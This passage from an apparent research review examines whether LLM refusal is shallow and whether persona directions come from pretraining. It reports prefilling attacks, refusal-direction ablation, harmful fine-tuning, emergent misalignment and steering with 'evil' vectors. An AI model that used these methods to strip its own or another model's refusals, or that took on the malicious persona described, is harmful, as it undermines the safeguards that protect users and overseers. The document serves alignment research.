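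Ordinary safety training concentrates on the opening of a response. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the data, since people rarely write examples that begin a harmful answer and then refuse. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, attribute it to pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning raises the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.05, this factor is 0.95. If it then gives a later word of the refusal a probability of 0.99, the factor is only 0.01, so training changes the model little once the refusal has begun.

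Their formal result assumes that later tokens are almost certain. In the two Llama base models they measured, the probabilities rose sharply after the first positions but levelled off at around 0.5, so the real effect is probably weaker than the idealised one. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers another reason, which doesn't depend on what the base model has learned. Early tokens influence all later predictions, so the parameters that affect early tokens receive training signals from many positions at once.

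Newer models had the same weakness. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) report in *Any-Depth Alignment* that 25 tokens of a harmful answer reduced refusal from nearly 100% to below 10% in several open models, including gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell below 25% at 100 tokens. The kind of training Qi and colleagues proposed reduced the weakness but did not remove it. With 500 tokens in place, Gemma 2 9B with that training refused 47–61% of the time on four sets of requests, compared with at most 1.3% for the ordinary version.

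Zhang and colleagues also found that the models continued to represent harm far into the answer. They inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn at many points in harmful and harmless answers. A linear classifier on the activations at those markers distinguished the two kinds of answer with more than 99.5% accuracy. Inserting the markers alone brought Claude Sonnet 4 back above 95% refusal, even after 500 tokens. The markers may partly create the signal by prompting a new assessment, but the information needed for that assessment must still be available. A representation of harm can therefore persist through the whole answer even though it influences the next word only briefly.

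Lyu and colleagues argue that counting tokens from the start misses part of the problem. They found that a short harmful passage in the middle of a refusal could make the rest of the answer harmful, even after many tokens of refusing. They argue that a more useful test of extent is whether the model can turn away from a harmful answer at any point.

Some recent training methods spread the effect of safety training across more of the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe answer. Unlike KL divergence, this measure shows whether training made a token more or less likely. Average suppression at positions 20–100 was 9.0 with a staged form of training, compared with 3.3 with standard DPO. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that a reasoning model had high, sustained KL divergence on safety prompts and low KL divergence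 on general prompts.

However, a short extent doesn't always mean weak control. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess the user's intent before it answers. The model's divergence from the untrained version was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded, because the decision had largely determined the rest of the response. A long extent over the chain of thought doesn't guarantee strong control either. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found reasoning models whose refusal scores stayed high during the chain of thought and dropped sharply in its final tokens.

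### Where the measures disagree

Experiments by Qi and colleagues show that the extent and durability of refusal can vary separately. The extra training extended refusal over many more tokens, but the resulting model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples. In another experiment, they left the extent alone and penalised changes to token probabilities during later fine-tuning, strongly for the first five tokens and weakly afterwards. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. This procedure could therefore make refusal more durable without extending it further into the answer.

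A representation can also be broad and yet easy to remove. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for weights that help a model write harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks. Setting about 0.0005–0.001% of all weights to zero (equivalent to 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion) greatly reduced harmful answers under jailbreaks. Weights identified from requests for malware also mattered for hate speech and physical harm, so the mechanism is broad across kinds of harm. Removing it left most general abilities intact.

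An ability that is easy to remove by deleting chosen weights is not necessarily easy to remove by training, and further fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the ability. Orgad and colleagues also stress that their result shows the identified weights are necessary, not sufficient. Keeping only those weights and deleting the rest would leave no working model. Similarly, showing that refusal depends on an ablated direction does not show that refusal depends on nothing else.

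A feature can also have an early position but little breadth, because few later computations may use it. For example, a hypothetical feature in the second layer might recognise dates in one particular format and affect only how the model copies them. It would be among the earliest things the network computes, yet ablating it would change only one minor behaviour.

### Which measure each version of the argument needs

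The claim that refusal is superficial because a little fine-tuning removes it is about durability, and supporting it requires comparing refusal with persona under similar fine-tuning. Jailbreaks that change how an answer begins are better evidence about extent because they involve no further training.

The claim that persona shapes the whole model, while refusal is a single habit, is about breadth. Testing it requires ablating each direction and checking the effects on the same list of behaviours. The claim that refusal is a thin filter just before the output is about position. Knowing when refusal arose in training or how easily it can be removed does not establish where in the network it lies.

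Concluding that refusal depends on a good-versus-bad persona axis requires evidence that changing the axis changes refusal. A mediation test must then measure how much of that effect passes through the refusal signal. If most of it does, the result would fit the earlier formula r = max(0, h − p − 2), in which the model computes refusal partly from persona. A large direct effect, which bypasses the refusal signal, would also make refusal depend on persona. Showing that the axis is broader or more durable than refusal would not replace these tests.

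## Whether good-and-bad persona directions come from pretraining

The argument that refusal rests on an older persona axis begins with the premise that directions separating good characters from bad ones arise in pretraining. That premise can mean at least four things:

1. The trait is readable: a classifier can tell from a pretraining checkpoint's activations whether a text shows it.
2. The trait is steerable: adding a vector extracted from a checkpoint changes how that checkpoint writes.
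3. The vector transfers: it also steers the finished assistant.
4. The model uses the direction unprompted, when no experimenter adds the vector and no prompt asks for the trait.

The argument holds only if the model uses the persona direction without being steered, because refusal can't ordinarily depend on a direction that matters only when someone steers along it. Most of the direct evidence, however, concerns steering and transfer.

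### Readable traits and untrained networks

Readability is weak evidence, because a classifier can separate harmful from harmless text using the activations of a network that has learned almost nothing. Maruyama and Pace took 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, starting with the untrained network, and computed the difference between the mean activations for harmful and ordinary requests at layer 15. When the weights were still close to random, this direction already separated new requests with an AUROC of about 0.9. Their exploratory report was rejected by LessWrong's automated filter and has not been peer reviewed, so the exact figures deserve caution. The direction probably works this early because a random network still gives each word its own vector, and enough of that information survives in the activations for a classifier to pick out requests that mention drugs or killing.

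Maruyama and Pace tested this by having a language model rewrite the test requests in different vocabulary. The AUROC near initialisation fell to roughly 0.6–0.8. On a set in which the harmless requests kept the structure of the harmful ones, it started lower still, at about 0.5–0.7, and rose over training, much as expected of something the model learns. They also repeated the extraction 20 times with randomly swapped labels. The average AUROC was 0.51, which is chance, but single runs at late checkpoints were far above or below it, so one run with shuffled labels is a poor control.

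A sufficiently flexible classifier can recover anything computable from its input, so its accuracy means little without a baseline. *Excess Separability* (2026) summarises the standard remedy for this kind of classifier and asks for two baselines: the same classifier trained on random labels, and the best classifier one can build from surface differences between the two sets of texts.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) applied the surface baseline to four finished base models and their successors. The main test set pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that contain the same alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Classifiers on the activations beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On a second set, the margin was 0.03 to 0.20, and the classifiers flagged 29% to 42% of the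 requests that sounded harmful but weren't. Finished base models seem to represent something about harm beyond vocabulary, although the classifiers also respond partly to whether a request merely sounds harmful. These results concern harmful requests rather than malicious characters, for which the evidence comes mainly from steering.

### Steering a checkpoint with its own vector

Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens. Seven of the checkpoints fall within the first 42 billion tokens. Base models don't follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex, for example as bent on causing suffering or as guided by a strong conscience. They then had the model continue a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet. They used a cutoff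 of 50 out of 100 for both trait and coherence to decide which answers to keep.

At 4.2 and 8.4 billion tokens, this procedure produced no usable vector, because the continuations were incoherent or did not show the trait. The first vectors appeared at 13 billion tokens, which is the 0.22% figure. The model may only then have written well enough for the method to work, so the representations could be older. Evil reached nearly its full steering effect at about this point, whereas humour was barely steerable even at the end of pretraining.

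Moskvoretskii and colleagues had a checkpoint from 21 billion tokens into pretraining continue a sentence about Alex dealing with business competitors. Without steering, the model wrote that he would produce things nobody else could, but when steered with the evil vector from the same checkpoint, it wrote that the only way to get rid of them was to kill them. The steering was strong, with the added vector half as long as a typical activation. In the finished base model, steering at this strength raised the average evil score on such prompts by only 11 points out of 100, with wide variation between answers.

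As controls, the experimenters also steered at five checkpoints with random vectors of the same length and with vectors computed after shuffling the labels, using three random seeds for each. The real vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect of these controls. The malicious text therefore can't be explained as the model's response to any large disturbance, and the evidence for steering is stronger than the evidence for readability. The early date also rules out the instruction data in midtraining as the source, since the model had not yet seen them.

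But the controls don't show that the early vector represents a character. Answers about a malicious Alex contain more violence and threats than answers about a kind one, and shuffling the labels removes that difference along with the difference in character. Steering towards the average activation of violent text would make violent words more likely, and a judge would probably score the result as evil. A stricter control would be to extract a vector from violent text without malice, such as accounts of battlefield surgery, and check whether it steers the model towards evil less than the early vector does.

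### From the base model to the assistant

Moskvoretskii and colleagues then added the vectors from base checkpoints to the post-trained versions of Olmo 3. Vectors from all periods of pretraining worked, and later ones generally worked better. They conclude that post-training inherits these directions instead of creating them, in line with the persona selection model.

The same steering had different effects at different stages of post-training. SFT reduced only the effect of the impolite vector, which makes sense because the example answers are polite. The effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors fell mainly at DPO, and reinforcement learning reduced them only slightly further. The evil vector seemed to have a stronger effect after SFT than before. Moskvoretskii and colleagues think this is because vectors are easier to extract from instruction-tuned models, but that can't explain a rise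 for vectors they had extracted from base checkpoints. The SFT model may instead respond more strongly to steering.

If DPO weakens the effect of a fixed push along a direction from pretraining, then it has changed what the rest of the network does with that direction. This conflicts with the view that post-training only adjusts how strongly the model activates directions set in pretraining. An old direction can therefore acquire a new causal role late in training, so we can infer little about that role from when the direction arose.

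The direction itself also changed considerably during pretraining. The earliest vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the vector for the same trait at the end. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions has a standard deviation of

1/√4096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.016,

so 0.3 is about 19 standard deviations from zero, which is very unlikely to be chance even in real activations. However, two vectors with a cosine of 0.3 are about 73 degrees apart. If *e* is the early vector and *f* the final one, both of length 1, then

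e = 0.3 f + 0.954 g,

where *g* is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to *f*. The squares of the two coefficients are 0.09 and 0.91, so only 9% of the early vector's squared length lies along the final direction.

This makes the successful transfer harder to interpret. For the evil trait, steering shifted the finished assistant's activations by 0.55 times their typical length. A shift of that size along the earliest vector consists of about 0.17 along the final direction *f* and about 0.52 along *g*. The movement along *f* might explain the whole effect, or the movement along *g* might also make the model more malicious by another route. Steering with *f* alone at a strength of 0.17 and with *g* alone at 0.52 could show which is true.

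Other results from the same experiments suggest that more than one direction can produce the same trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted separate evil vectors from the final base model using character descriptions, dialogues and short stories. The cosines between these vectors were all below 0.5, yet each vector steered the model towards evil on the other kinds of text, though the dialogue vector's effect on stories was not statistically significant. Using a different language model as the judge changed the vectors much less, and those for the same trait had cosines of at least 0.93. The kind of evil in the answers also shifted during training. Sadism, meaning harm for pleasure, became more common early in the evil vector's development, so the early and late vectors may represent somewhat different characters.

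A low cosine could also come from changes in the whole activation space that are unrelated to personas. Tsatsos found that instruction tuning and distillation (here, fine-tuning on answers from a stronger reasoning model) turned the direction between safe and unsafe requests by 17 to 35 degrees. Under distillation, 38 control directions for properties unrelated to safety turned by similar amounts. A classifier trained on the base model performed about the same on the models derived from it, with AUROC changes between −0.011 and +0.027 on the main test set. To interpret the figure of 0.3, one would need to know how far unrelated directions turned between the same two checkpoints of Olmo 3.

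The replication on Apertus-8B, another open model, is less favourable to the premise. Persona vectors were present at its earliest available checkpoint, at 210 billion tokens (1.4% of pretraining). Sycophantic and impolite vectors from throughout pretraining mostly still steered the chat version, but evil vectors from before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens barely did. Evil is the trait that matters most to the argument, and its vectors transferred reliably only from about the last eighth of pretraining.

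The evil vector's weak transfer to Apertus may be partly due to the test. To keep the answers coherent, Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered the Apertus chat model less strongly for evil (0.3 times the typical activation length) than for sycophantic (0.5) or impolite (0.7). But the evil vector transferred worse in Apertus than in Olmo 3 even though the persona vectors drifted less in Apertus, at least from the first available checkpoint. Geometric similarity evidently doesn't reliably predict whether an early vector will work in the finished assistant.

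### Emergent misalignment as evidence of unprompted use

Emergent misalignment is the best available evidence that models use persona directions without being prompted or steered to. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Those questions don't prompt the model to play a villain, so if a persona direction produces the answers, the fine-tuned model must be activating it on its own.

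In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested this in GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the model's middle layer and ranked the features by how much their activity increased after harmful fine-tuning. They then steered with the top 1,000 and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. Adding the strongest, the "toxic persona" feature, made the original model malicious, and subtracting it suppressed the malicious answers of fine-tuned models. Its change in activity perfectly separated the aligned from the misaligned models in their experiments. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

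Their explanation, like the persona selection model, starts with characters learned in pretraining. When fine-tuning rewards bad answers, activating a malicious character makes those answers more probable, which reduces the training loss. The character's many other habits then appear elsewhere. The effect also occurred in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so it does not depend on safety training.

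Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the persona directions come from pretraining, but their method can't establish this. They trained the autoencoder on pretraining text because they expected the important representations to form during pretraining. That choice made it hard to find any feature that fine-tuning had created and pretraining text never activated. They also compared a finished chat model before and after harmful fine-tuning, so a feature that was already present could have come from either pretraining or ordinary post-training.

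*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) narrows this gap a little. Activations on the evaluation questions, whether from the pretrained model or the instruction-tuned one, predicted how aligned the answers would be after narrow fine-tuning. Something established in pretraining therefore influences where the bad behaviour will appear, but the finding doesn't show that it is a persona.

Open models vary greatly in their susceptibility to emergent misalignment, even though all of them were presumably pretrained on text about villains. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping the fine-tuning early avoided it in most cases. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), susceptibility across eight open models spanned almost the full range of the measure, and Qwen3.8-27B showed practically none. If models do learn villain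 characters in pretraining, how readily a later stage activates one seems to depend on other things as well, including the length of the fine-tuning.

### One misalignment direction or several

The good-versus-bad axis exists only if different kinds of bad behaviour share a direction. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, found evidence for this in Qwen2.5-14B. They fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice and computed a direction as the difference between its mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Ablating this direction from a separate model fine-tuned on reckless extreme-sports advice reduced misaligned answers from 20.2% to 4.5%. Adding a similarly extracted direction to the ordinary chat model made up to 50% of its answers misaligned.

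Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that this convergence depends on similar training data. The medical, financial and sports data share a format in which a user seeks advice. In an Olmo model, the direction from medical advice had an average cosine of 0.77 with the one from financial advice but −0.04 with the one from insecure code. Ablating the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice increased misalignment. Changing only the format of the training data, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

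Li and colleagues also dispute that the model switches to an evil persona. Using the model from before the harmful fine-tuning, they measured the distance between each evaluation prompt's activation and the average activation for the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the model's answers were more malicious on prompts closer to the data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This pattern did not appear when they instead told a model to be evil in its prompt. A complete switch of persona should affect near and distant prompts about equally, so the correlation is good evidence against one. It is weaker evidence against persona features, because a model could activate the same feature more strongly on prompts that resemble its training data.

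*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) trained classifiers for harmful behaviour on one misaligned model and tested them on another. They beat chance in all 30 pairings, which suggests some shared structure, although classifiers can pick up on shared vocabulary as well as shared character. Wang and colleagues found that their ten features were more similar to one another than random features are, but not equivalent, and that steering with different ones caused different kinds of misbehaviour. For instance, steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations without making the answers more factually wrong. These results fit a family of partly overlapping directions better than a single axis.

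### A small late update with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is awkward for the idea that late changes are superficial, because a tiny late change can affect behaviour on many topics. Soligo and colleagues produced it with a very small adapter, an added set of weights trained while the rest of the network stays frozen. The adapter changes the output of one MLP from *y* to

y′ = y + (a·x) b,

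where *x* is the MLP's internal activation and *a* and *b* are the only vectors that training adjusts. The fine-tuned model therefore adds one fixed direction, *b*, by an amount that varies from token to token.

On one reading, this update amplifies an older feature, and that feature causes the behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* supports that reading. Models can learn to give bad advice in only one domain, but this takes an extra penalty for changing behaviour elsewhere. The general solution reaches a lower loss, is more robust to perturbations and has more effect on the model's predictions on pretraining data. Fine-tuning may therefore generalise because pretraining has already made the general direction effective, so a small change along it has a large effect on behaviour.

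On the other reading, the late change is deep, since removing one small adapter would restore normal behaviour on many topics. The geometry gives this reading some support. The difference-in-means direction separates the model's misaligned answers from its aligned ones, and the vector *b* had a cosine of only 0.04 with it at the same layer. For random vectors in Qwen's 5,120 dimensions, that cosine is less than three standard deviations from zero. Removing the direction from *b* reduced misalignment by only 30%, so most of the update's effect did not come from writing directly along it.

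The effects of *b* and the difference-in-means direction seem to converge in later layers. Soligo and colleagues steered with each separately and found that the resulting changes further on in the network had a cosine of 0.42, well above the figure for random vectors. Ablating the difference-in-means direction from the residual stream at layer 24, where the adapter sits, reduced misalignment by 76%, and ablating it at all layers reduced it by 98%. This resembles a mediation result, in which the new vector *b* starts the process but affects behaviour almost entirely through a direction that the ordinary chat model also responds to.

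The two readings are compatible if one specifies how depth is measured. The adapter is trained late but has a broad effect because the network already contains something broad for it to act on. Its broad effect therefore doesn't show that it built a new persona. It is also uncertain when the mediating direction arose, since Soligo and colleagues extracted it from a fine-tuned model. A more direct test would take an evil vector from an early base checkpoint and ablate it from an emergently misaligned descendant of the same model. If the malicious answers stopped, the late update would have been acting through something from pretraining.

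Emergent misalignment looks shallow when judged by its durability. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated it in GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the almost immediate recovery in its own experiments came largely from a difference in response length between the datasets. With response lengths equalised, further training could still move the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. The speed of such reversals may therefore depend partly on accidental properties of the data.

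### Tracing persona features to documents

If persona features come from pretraining, some pretraining documents should have taught them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for such documents. They fine-tuned four open chat models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and on good advice from the same domains. For each sparse-autoencoder feature *i*, they calculated

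Δᵢ = average activity in the misaligned model − average activity in the aligned model.

Comparing two fine-tuned models cancels out the changes that come only from training on medicine or law. The researchers chose about 30 promising features per model and steered with each one.

Steering with about a fifth of these features caused emergent misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after the most effective harmful fine-tuning. In the Llama 3.1 8B model trained on bad medical advice, steering also reduced misaligned answers, from 22.9% to 1.7%, when it increased a feature connected with the assistant's role. Features picked at random from those that had changed most almost never caused coherent misalignment.

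Vetter and colleagues then took 23 of the causal features and ranked one million web documents by how strongly each document activated them. The top documents included stories about dark villains, accounts of domination and coercion, and sarcastic opinion pieces on many subjects. Fandom pages describing fictional characters were common.

Retrieving these documents does not show that the model learned the feature from them. Every feature activates more on some documents than on others, so the method would return matching documents wherever the feature came from. If chat training had created a feature for declining requests, its top documents might still be rejection letters and customer-service replies. The million documents also come from a different, open corpus, because the developers have not published the models' pretraining data. Vetter and colleagues accept both points and call their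 attribution correlational.

The strongest feature illustrates the difficulty. It responds to attempts to talk an assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode, and its top-activating web documents fit a villain profile more clearly than those of any other feature. Pretraining on fiction and online discussion of chatbots could have produced it, but post-training on attempted jailbreaks could also have shaped it, perhaps by linking an existing villain feature to the assistant.

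To see whether the documents could at least reactivate the features, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the top 1,000 documents for one of its features. Activity rose for 21 of the 23 features. They then selected documents for three features, paired them with suitable user prompts, fine-tuned models on the pairs, and measured misalignment and incoherence. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 27B trained on 1,000 pairs at the same learning rate.

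| Training pairs | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents, lightly cleaned | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Model-written pairs based on those documents | 10.4% | 9.6% |

When the model-written pairs started from random documents instead, the rate of misaligned answers was 4.0%, so the villainous content contributes. But it caused coherent misalignment only after a language model had turned it into questions and answers. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character from pretraining to the assistant's role rather than teach the model a new one. Their results fit that idea but don't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of model-written phrasing.

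Changing the pretraining data would be a better test of origin, and two studies have done versions of this. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used artificial tasks, each with an aligned and a misaligned way of answering, and varied the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%. For a hard task, a larger share made later misalignment spread more widely, and the ratio of this spread to the effect on the trained task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. For an easy task, the ratio stayed at roughly 0.27 to 0.31. In this simplified setting, pretraining data can affect how far a late change spreads, but doesn't always.

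*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied how much of language models' pretraining text discussed AI systems and how it portrayed them. This affected the models' baseline behaviour, but all four models became emergently misaligned on all three harmful datasets, and no version of the pretraining data gave consistent protection. The result counts against the idea that stories about malicious AI are a necessary source of the persona features. Stories about human villains could still be necessary, since filtering out text about AI would leave most fiction in place. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models with and without the villain stories and checking whether the persona features still form. Vetter and colleagues say this experiment was beyond their computing budget.

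## Whether refusal comes from chat training

The argument's second premise is that refusal arises in post-training. Developers train chat models to refuse and usually don't train base models to do so, which supports the premise. But to refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise that the request is harmful, turn that recognition into a signal to refuse, and write the refusal, and these abilities could arise at different stages of training.

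Researchers investigate where a representation originates by transferring directions between a base model and the chat model trained from it. Forward transfer uses the base model's direction in the chat model, and backward transfer uses the chat model's direction in the base model. For refusal, backward transfer works much better than forward transfer, so each side of the debate over whether refusal comes from chat training can cite an experiment.

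### The chat model's direction in the base model

Arditi and colleagues asked whether safety training creates the refusal direction or repurposes something that already exists. They ran four chat models and the corresponding base models on harmful and harmless instructions. For each instruction, they measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the chat model's refusal direction. In both the base and chat models, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. They conclude that the direction exists before safety training, which repurposes it for refusal.

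This tests only whether the distinction can be read from the base models' activations, since the researchers did not steer or ablate those models. Maruyama and Pace found that even a nearly untrained network can separate harmful from ordinary requests, largely by vocabulary. The harmless instructions in this comparison came from a general instruction dataset, so they probably shared few words with requests for bombs or malware. Still, the chat model's vector separated the base model's activations without any adjustment, so chat training must have left the geometry of this distinction roughly in place.

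### Base models that refuse

Arditi and colleagues also state that base models do not refuse harmful requests. Experiments from 2024, which Du and colleagues cite, found that some do. The experimenters formatted 100 harmful requests as exchanges between a user and an assistant, and gave them to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions.

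Du and colleagues measured a refusal rate of only 21% in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but even that shows that pretraining can produce some refusal. The exact rate means little, because small changes to a prompt can greatly change what a base model writes. The prompt's layout also matters, because a plausible continuation of a dialogue with an assistant has the assistant decline to help with a crime.

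The experimenters then intervened on the base models. Adding a refusal direction from either the base model or the chat model raised refusal of harmful requests above 88%, but also made the base models refuse harmless ones. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating the direction nearly eliminated refusal. This is much better evidence than the reading test because it shows that the later layers of these base models could already convert the chat model's refusal signal into a refusal. The experimenters conclude that, in these two models, chat training mainly strengthens a mechanism that pretraining built.

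The main objection is that these may not be base models in the traditional sense. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came out after ChatGPT's answers had spread across the web, and a model pretrained on those answers could learn to refuse by imitating them. Developers also shape the pretraining data. The technical report for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, describes adding instruction data, which could teach refusal directly, and text written by earlier Qwen models. The Gemma 2 report describes filtering out unsafe text. This removes examples of people helping with harmful requests, which could make refusal more likely by comparison.

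LLaMA 1 is a useful test of this objection because its developers collected its web text before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Its base version also refused about half of the harmful requests. Pythia 12B, also trained on text from before ChatGPT, refused 13%. When the experimenters added a system prompt describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them. Pretraining on ordinary human text can therefore teach a model to refuse requests.

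But the base model, LLaMA 1, gave short, blunt refusals, whereas its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Steering with the base model's own direction often produced what the experimenters call incompetent refusals, in which the model claims that it doesn't understand the request or can't help. It may have learned these from the many people online who answer a question by saying they don't know how to do something.

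The ablation results for LLaMA 1 also differed from those for the newer models. Ablating the refusal direction did not stop the base model from refusing. Ablating Vicuna's own direction stopped it from refusing, but ablating the base model's direction did not. Chat training therefore seems to have changed the mechanism considerably. But this evidence comes from one rather weak model, which sometimes just repeated the request. Its limited ability might explain the difference from Qwen and Gemma just as well as the age of its training data does.

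The contamination objection also shows that "comes from chat training" can refer to either the stage where a model learns refusal or the original source of the behaviour. If Qwen's base model learned refusal from another model's transcripts, it learned the behaviour in pretraining, but the content originally came from chat training. The depth premise concerns the stage, because it depends on how much training a representation receives. The source matters for the claim that refusal is an artificial addition to what a model learns from human writing. That claim could be true even if refusal arose in pretraining.

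### What carries over to the chat model

Du and colleagues tested forward transfer, using the truthfulness direction as a comparison. In Llama 3.1 8B, they took the difference in mean activations between true and false statements, separately for the base model and for Instruct, Meta's chat version. The two directions had a high cosine similarity. The base model's direction distinguished true from false statements in the Instruct model's activations with 81–99% accuracy on six datasets, always within four percentage points of the Instruct model's own direction.

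It also worked for steering. Du and colleagues showed the model a statement, asked whether it was true, and calculated

D = P("TRUE") − P("FALSE").

For false statements, the effect of adding the direction is

effect = (D after − D before) / (1 − D before),

so 0 means no change and 1 means that the model becomes certain the false statements are true. If D rises from −0.90 to 0.81, for example, the effect is 1.71/1.90 = 0.9. A matching formula applies to true statements. In the Instruct model, the base model's direction had an effect of 0.66–0.90 across the six sets, and the Instruct model's own direction had an effect of 0.62–0.88. Post-training evidently preserved both the direction and its influence on the answer.

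To test refusal, Du and colleagues followed the method of Arditi and colleagues, ablating directions while the model responded to 100 harmful requests and adding them while it responded to 100 harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of responses that began with a typical refusal phrase.

| Chat model | Intervention | No intervention | Its own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
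| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Ablation, harmful requests | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Addition, harmless requests | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT only | Ablation, harmful requests | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT only | Addition, harmless requests | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 9B chat | Ablation, harmful requests | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 9B chat | Addition, harmless requests | 2% | 75% | 9% |
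| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | Ablation, harmful requests | 85% | 4% | 13% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | Addition, harmless requests | 3% | 68% | 27% |

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the base model's refusal direction had almost no effect, and its cosine similarity with the Instruct model's direction was very low. The result for Gemma was similar. These results are the best direct evidence for the second premise.

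Du and colleagues found that ablating the base model's direction lowered the Qwen chat model's refusal rate from 85% to 13%, nearly as far as ablating the chat model's own direction. They describe this transfer as unsuccessful too, but much of the chat model's refusal seems to pass through a direction found in its base model. This would be expected if Qwen 1.5 was pretrained on instruction data, as Qwen2 was. However, the model is very small, and its developers have said little about its training data.

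The SFT model is a partial exception the other way. Adding the base model's direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, although ablating that direction had no effect on its refusal of harmful ones. Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT model is more inclined to refuse than the Instruct model, and that DPO may have made the Instruct model less so. The SFT model comes from Tulu 3, a separate project that fine-tuned the same base model on its own data, and is not an earlier stage of the Instruct model. Comparing the two therefore can't test this explanation, because any difference could come from the data as well as from DPO.

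Du and colleagues also applied the Tulu SFT model's refusal direction to Meta's Instruct model, which shares the same base model. Ablating the direction lowered refusal of harmful requests from 98% to 36%, and adding it raised refusal of harmless ones from 0% to 98%. Two separate post-training efforts had produced partly interchangeable refusal directions, perhaps because their safety data was similar. Alternatively, both efforts may have used some structure in the base model that the base model's own refusal direction fails to capture.

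That direction may well be a poor measure of what the Llama base model contains. Ablating it from the base model only lowered refusal from 21% to 17%, so it accounted for little of the refusal even there. The method also selected directions from different tokens, the fourth from last in the base model and the last in the Instruct model. This could lower both the cosine similarity and the transfer, though it can't explain the result for Gemma, where both directions came from the last token at the same layer. The experimenters also added each direction at its original length, so a short base vector would have had a weak effect. Length doesn't affect ablation, so the ablation results are easier to interpret.

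Factual knowledge transfers in the opposite way. Du and colleagues recorded a model's activations on a true statement, such as one placing a city in the right country, and copied them into a run on a false one. This usually made the post-trained model call the false statement true, even when the activations came from the base model. Activations from the post-trained model often did not have this effect on the base model. Post-trained models can therefore still use the base model's representations of facts, but they have also developed new ones that the base model can't use.

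The chat model's refusal signal can affect the base model, but the base model's difference in means between harmful and harmless requests has little effect on the chat model. This is probably because the base model seldom refuses, so it produces little refusal signal and its difference in means mainly captures how the requests themselves differ.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate the recognition of harm from the refusal signal in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared the activation at the last token of the user's request with the activation at the last formatting token before the answer. When they left out the formatting tokens, Llama 3 refused 58.9% of harmful requests, down from 96%, and the other two models had smaller drops.

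Harmfulness and refusal usually go together, so Zhao and colleagues looked at the models' mistakes, namely harmful requests they had accepted and harmless ones they had refused. For each activation *h*, they computed

s = cos(h, mean of refused harmful requests) − cos(h, mean of accepted harmless requests).

At the last token of the request, *s* was mostly positive for accepted harmful requests and mostly negative for refused harmless ones, so the activations reflected whether a request was harmful. At the last formatting token, the signs reversed, so the activations reflected whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, this reversal appeared only in the later layers.

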